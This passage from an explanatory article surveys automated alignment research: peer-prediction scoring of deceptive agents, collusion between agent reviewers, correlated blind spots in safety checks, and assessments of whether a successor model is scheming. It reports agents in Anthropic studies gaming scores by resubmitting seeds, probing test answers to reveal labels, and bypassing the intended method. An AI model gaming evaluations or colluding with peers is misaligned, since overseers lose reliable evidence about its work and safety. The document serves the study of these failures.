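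Scoring with a much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, still favoured honesty when two of the four participants deceived. Qiu and colleagues write in the text that this expert could also detect a deceptive majority, but their caption for the relevant figure reports mixed results for three deceivers. They also used this expert to check how one participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored higher overall in every mix, including three deceivers out of four. This is encouraging for training, where what matters is whether an agent gains by changing its behaviour. In evaluation, however, a developer would still see a deceptive model at or near the top of some rankings.

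The scores might also reward similar wording, since copies of one model tend to use the same phrases and the expert has to predict the target's exact words. To check this, Qiu and colleagues tested participants from different model families and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The advantage of a large gap in size remained, as it did with the misleading model from Wen and colleagues' experiment on human feedback, so the method doesn't depend only on similar wording or an honest majority. Models from different families can still share a mistake, for example if they learned from the same flawed sources, and none of these tests isolated such mistakes. For collusion, Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for guarantees like those in computer networks that keep working when a limited number of machines send false messages.

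Work on human reviewers suggests that collusion could also begin between agents that have never dealt with each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes that research using peer prediction for academic reviewing has mostly assumed that reviewers have no stake in the result. It models how strangers with a stake find each other and trade favourable reviews, and points out that language models have made such reviews easy to write. AI agents that approve each other's work have such a stake if approval brings them a reward.

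*PROVE* (2026) addresses collusion by rewarding agents for checking evidence rather than for agreeing. Two agents that run on the same model do a series of tasks, exchange messages for five rounds, and then accept or reject each other's work. A simple program, with no model judge, checks whether each agent received the other's complete log. It cuts the log into stretches of 50 characters and requires at least 99 percent of them to appear word for word in the messages. If an agent accepts work without receiving the log, the acceptance counts as unverified, however confident the agent's verdict.

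The program can confirm that the log arrived, but not that the agent understood it. If two copies of the same model misread a vibration log in the same way, they could still exchange complete logs and approve the same wrong estimate.

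## Alignment research done by AI agents

Developers have begun to give agents *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and finding out whether they do. This research is hard for people to judge, and the decisive test of its conclusions may come only when a developer deploys a system that could do serious harm. Many copies of one model may also produce most of the evidence, and copies can approve the same wrong conclusion about whether a system is safe, just as they can approve the same wrong estimate for a pump.

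### The overall safety assessment

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps to make the next one safe. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to train and test Agent N+1. They then produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. An overconfident assessment could therefore lead the developer to deploy an unsafe agent and use it to assess the next one.

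Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that aren't scheming could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because the assessment depends on tasks that people judge poorly. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail: Agent N could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align its successor.

A research task is called *crisp* if success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, are dangerous when human judgement of them is also systematically flawed.

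A safety assessment involves at least two of these dangerous tasks. Since nobody can safely test whether a powerful agent would do serious harm, researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave, and have to decide how much they can infer about the real agent from the results. They also have to combine many such results into one probability, although the same mistake may affect several of them.

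At first, agents would mostly run experiments, while people chose the goals and weighed the evidence. Even then, an agent testing a model for misbehaviour would have to decide which behaviour to look for and how to describe it. Later, agents might invent the measures and draft the assessments themselves, and people would review the work much as a funding body reviews grants.

Human researchers make lasting mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. That delay was tolerable in physics, but a developer relying on a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

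### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect more trouble from agents' research than from people's. Training agents for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow. Finally, agents that share weights, training data and training methods will tend to make the same mistakes. The paper's introduction also cites the volume of research as a reason, since reviewers in a hurry catch less and a larger body of work can have more hidden connections between its parts.

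The argument about incomprehensible solutions is a conjecture about future systems. Shared mistakes are easier to study because researchers can already measure how often current models make them.

### Ten checks with one blind spot

Suppose a developer runs ten checks on a new agent, and each misses a serious flaw 10 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten checks will miss the flaw once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten share a blind spot that hides the flaw, they will all miss it at least 5 percent of the time, which is at least 500 million times as often.

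The table compares the two cases. In the last column, each check still misses 10 percent of flaws overall, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the blind spot.

| Number of checks | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The difference also affects the safety assessment. Suppose the researchers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the agent is scheming, and that an agent that isn't scheming always passes. After ten passes, they would put the chance of scheming at one in 40 billion if they treated the checks as independent, but at about 1.2 percent if they allowed for the blind spot. Passing an eleventh check of the same kind would barely change the 1.2 percent estimate. Passing an independent check without the blind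 spot would lower it to about 0.12 percent, even if that check also missed 10 percent of flaws.

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, the assessment will be far too confident, even if each paper is correct given the assumption. Shared assumptions can also suddenly become false. For example, if the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out will be wrong at once.

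Experiments with model judges suggest that a 5 percent blind spot is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be errors in the reference labels. Huang and colleagues found such errors in other work when they let models dispute experts' verdicts.

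Using different models as judges reduces their shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 versions of model judges to check product data. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though together they did better than any single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. None of these judges assessed the safety of an AI system, where errors could overlap more or less.

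An "effective number" of judges can also understate the risk that all of them fail. By the same formula, the ten checks in the table are worth about 1.9 independent ones, which would all miss a flaw 1.3 percent of the time. The ten checks actually all miss a flaw 5 percent of the time. The formula uses only the correlations between pairs, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of results can depend on each other even when no pair does. For example, if three checks each miss 10 percent of flaws and every pair is independent, all three could still miss the same flaw 1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if they were fully independent.

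A developer could plant known flaws and count how often several checks miss the same one. This works only if some of the planted flaws fall in the checks' shared blind spot, and people who share the checks' assumptions are unlikely to think of those flaws. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would leave fewer connections between papers to work out, but if an agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers use to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other, though these can represent only the dependencies that someone has noticed.

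### Two ways to train agents for this work

Since human approval is an unreliable reward for these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. In *generalisation*, developers train an agent on a task they can score and rely on the skill carrying over to one they can't. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment to test whether a new model is honest. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests score models as honest when they are only cautious, the agent will have learned to predict those incorrect scores.

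Developers also can't measure whether the skill has carried over without judging the new experiments, which is the task they found too hard. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the work.

Some people expect that training models on a wider range of checkable tasks will be enough to make them good at fuzzy tasks too, and models already perform well on some of these, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so developers could train models directly on those judgements. Success at writing is therefore little evidence of how models will perform on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

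The other route is scalable oversight, which would improve the judgements themselves. Developers could choose and train reviewers more carefully, or use a method such as debate to break a hard question into parts that people can check. Some parts will still lack a clear answer. For instance, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a far more capable agent, and a mistake there could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

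Even if people judge every part correctly, they still have to combine their judgments. In the original form of debate, a claim follows by deduction from smaller claims. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities whose errors are correlated, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method handles this satisfactorily. In the example of the ten checks, reviewers could be right that each check misses 10 percent of flaws and still be far off about the share of flaws that all ten miss.

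### Nine agents and a problem with a score

Anthropic's studies of automated researchers avoid most of these difficulties by choosing problems that a program can score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model represents people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

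(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75 percent scores 0.75.

The models had 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents shared their findings on a forum and reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

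The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. When the task was to judge computer programs, agents ran the programs instead of learning from the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says they disqualified the entries they caught. Even without cheating, the best of many noisy scores will be somewhat too high, so results on other data are better evidence.

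On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for programming, where the human baseline was about half as high. A second method scored 0.75 for mathematics but made the student worse at programming. The researchers kept the structure of the agents' methods and adjusted only the settings. Such tests can still miss some shortcuts, because several tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also worked on the harder held-out problems.

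The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The method raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* mentioned this failure in its headline. This is the study's only production result, but one trial is weak evidence against the whole approach. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The study reports no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

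### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They chose these partly because public benchmarks already measure them. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument and consider these problems comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark measures whether a fix works and the result doesn't depend on a fallible person's judgement.

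For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. Improvement on each benchmark was measured as the fraction of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that the method closed, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counted as half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper about its method, and it couldn't revise the paper after seeing the result.

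The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most results held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios to test another. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements and didn't merely fit the benchmarks they were optimising.

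The comparison with human researchers is less informative. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20 percent. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, one of which made more than 150 attempts, whereas the human figure averages every proposal, and the people who wrote the proposals couldn't test or revise them. Anthropic says the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by 20 percent. Anthropic and Chen and colleagues both say the comparison isn't direct.

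The retraining probably also made the models worse at following instructions, which the safeguards didn't catch. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed the check on general abilities, because with 200 prompts it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If retraining had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because the models answered the same prompts, but a drop in all ten scores is still hard to dismiss as chance.

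In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version had closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The 65 percent figure may be too high because the agent used Petri scores to choose between its attempts. The audit also covered only the ten failures.

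Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was a method they reported as best. The count includes only cheating that another copy of Opus 4.8 detected when it read the agents' records. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this copy caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. But Claude models also proposed the methods, approved the code, and ran and graded the Petri audits, so a shared blind spot could affect every stage. The benchmarks that a simple rule can score offer some protection against this.

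### What success on a benchmark leaves open

Both studies show that agents can search well for a method when they can compare methods by a score. People still decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks represented them. They would also have to decide what a large drop in deception by a model with 2 billion parameters implies about a much more capable one. Neither study tested whether agents could produce an overall safety assessment.

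Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and that the results don't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. But it suggests that a good weak-to-strong method could help train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. On such tasks, researchers couldn't calculate the gap recovered, because the formula requires a student trained on correct labels. They would have to trust that the method generalises, though one that worked on mathematics did harm on programming.

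The studies also give some support to the worry about correlated research. In the August study, 98 percent of the methods proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the April study, agents without assigned starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress. This similarity matters little if researchers can use a benchmark to find the best version, but a safety assessment that counted hundreds of these results as separate evidence would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

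*Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that the real question is when machines can set research directions effectively. In the August study, agents that started from human researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own. This is a partial answer, because it covers only the choice of method for a problem that people had already defined and supplied with a score. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations, which is largely the fuzzy work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

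### Would people simply trust the research less?

One reader of the forum summary by Bowkis and colleagues objected that they worry too much about overconfidence and too little about bad evidence. The reader argued that people will know some AI-generated research is poor, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-generated papers might then be worth only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main problem would be slow progress.

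Giving each paper less weight doesn't correct for mistakes the papers share. Suppose ten papers each appear to multiply the odds that an agent is safe by ten, and a sceptical reader counts each as only doubling them. The ten papers would still multiply the odds by 1,024. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten would miss the danger if the agent were unsafe, together they can justify multiplying the odds by at most 20. The reader has to discount the papers as a group, which requires some idea of what they have in common.

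Another reader compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how often loans would default together, and combining that data more carefully wouldn't have revealed the danger. An engineer who tests physical AI systems was more hopeful about one part of the problem, because testers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them a system has faced, and keep looking for situations missing from the list. The engineer conceded that this doesn't help with correlated evidence or show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment.

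Another objection was that many people hope agents will build a theory of alignment from scratch, not just run safety tests on the next model. A good theory might reduce the evidence that people have to combine, but they would still have to judge whether its assumptions hold for real systems, which is another fuzzy task.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort in noting that the difficulty of evaluating work also holds back automation in other fields, including AI capabilities research, so companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem. He cautions that the solution may come too late, and that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than most other fields.

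Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would test agents' judgement more directly than a benchmark for deception does. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a finished project whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, then compare how the agents continue the project with what people did. They could test whether an oversight method helps non-experts with questions that experts can answer. Or one team could instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tried to find them. This last experiment would only measure how well the second team finds planted errors, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody knows are there.
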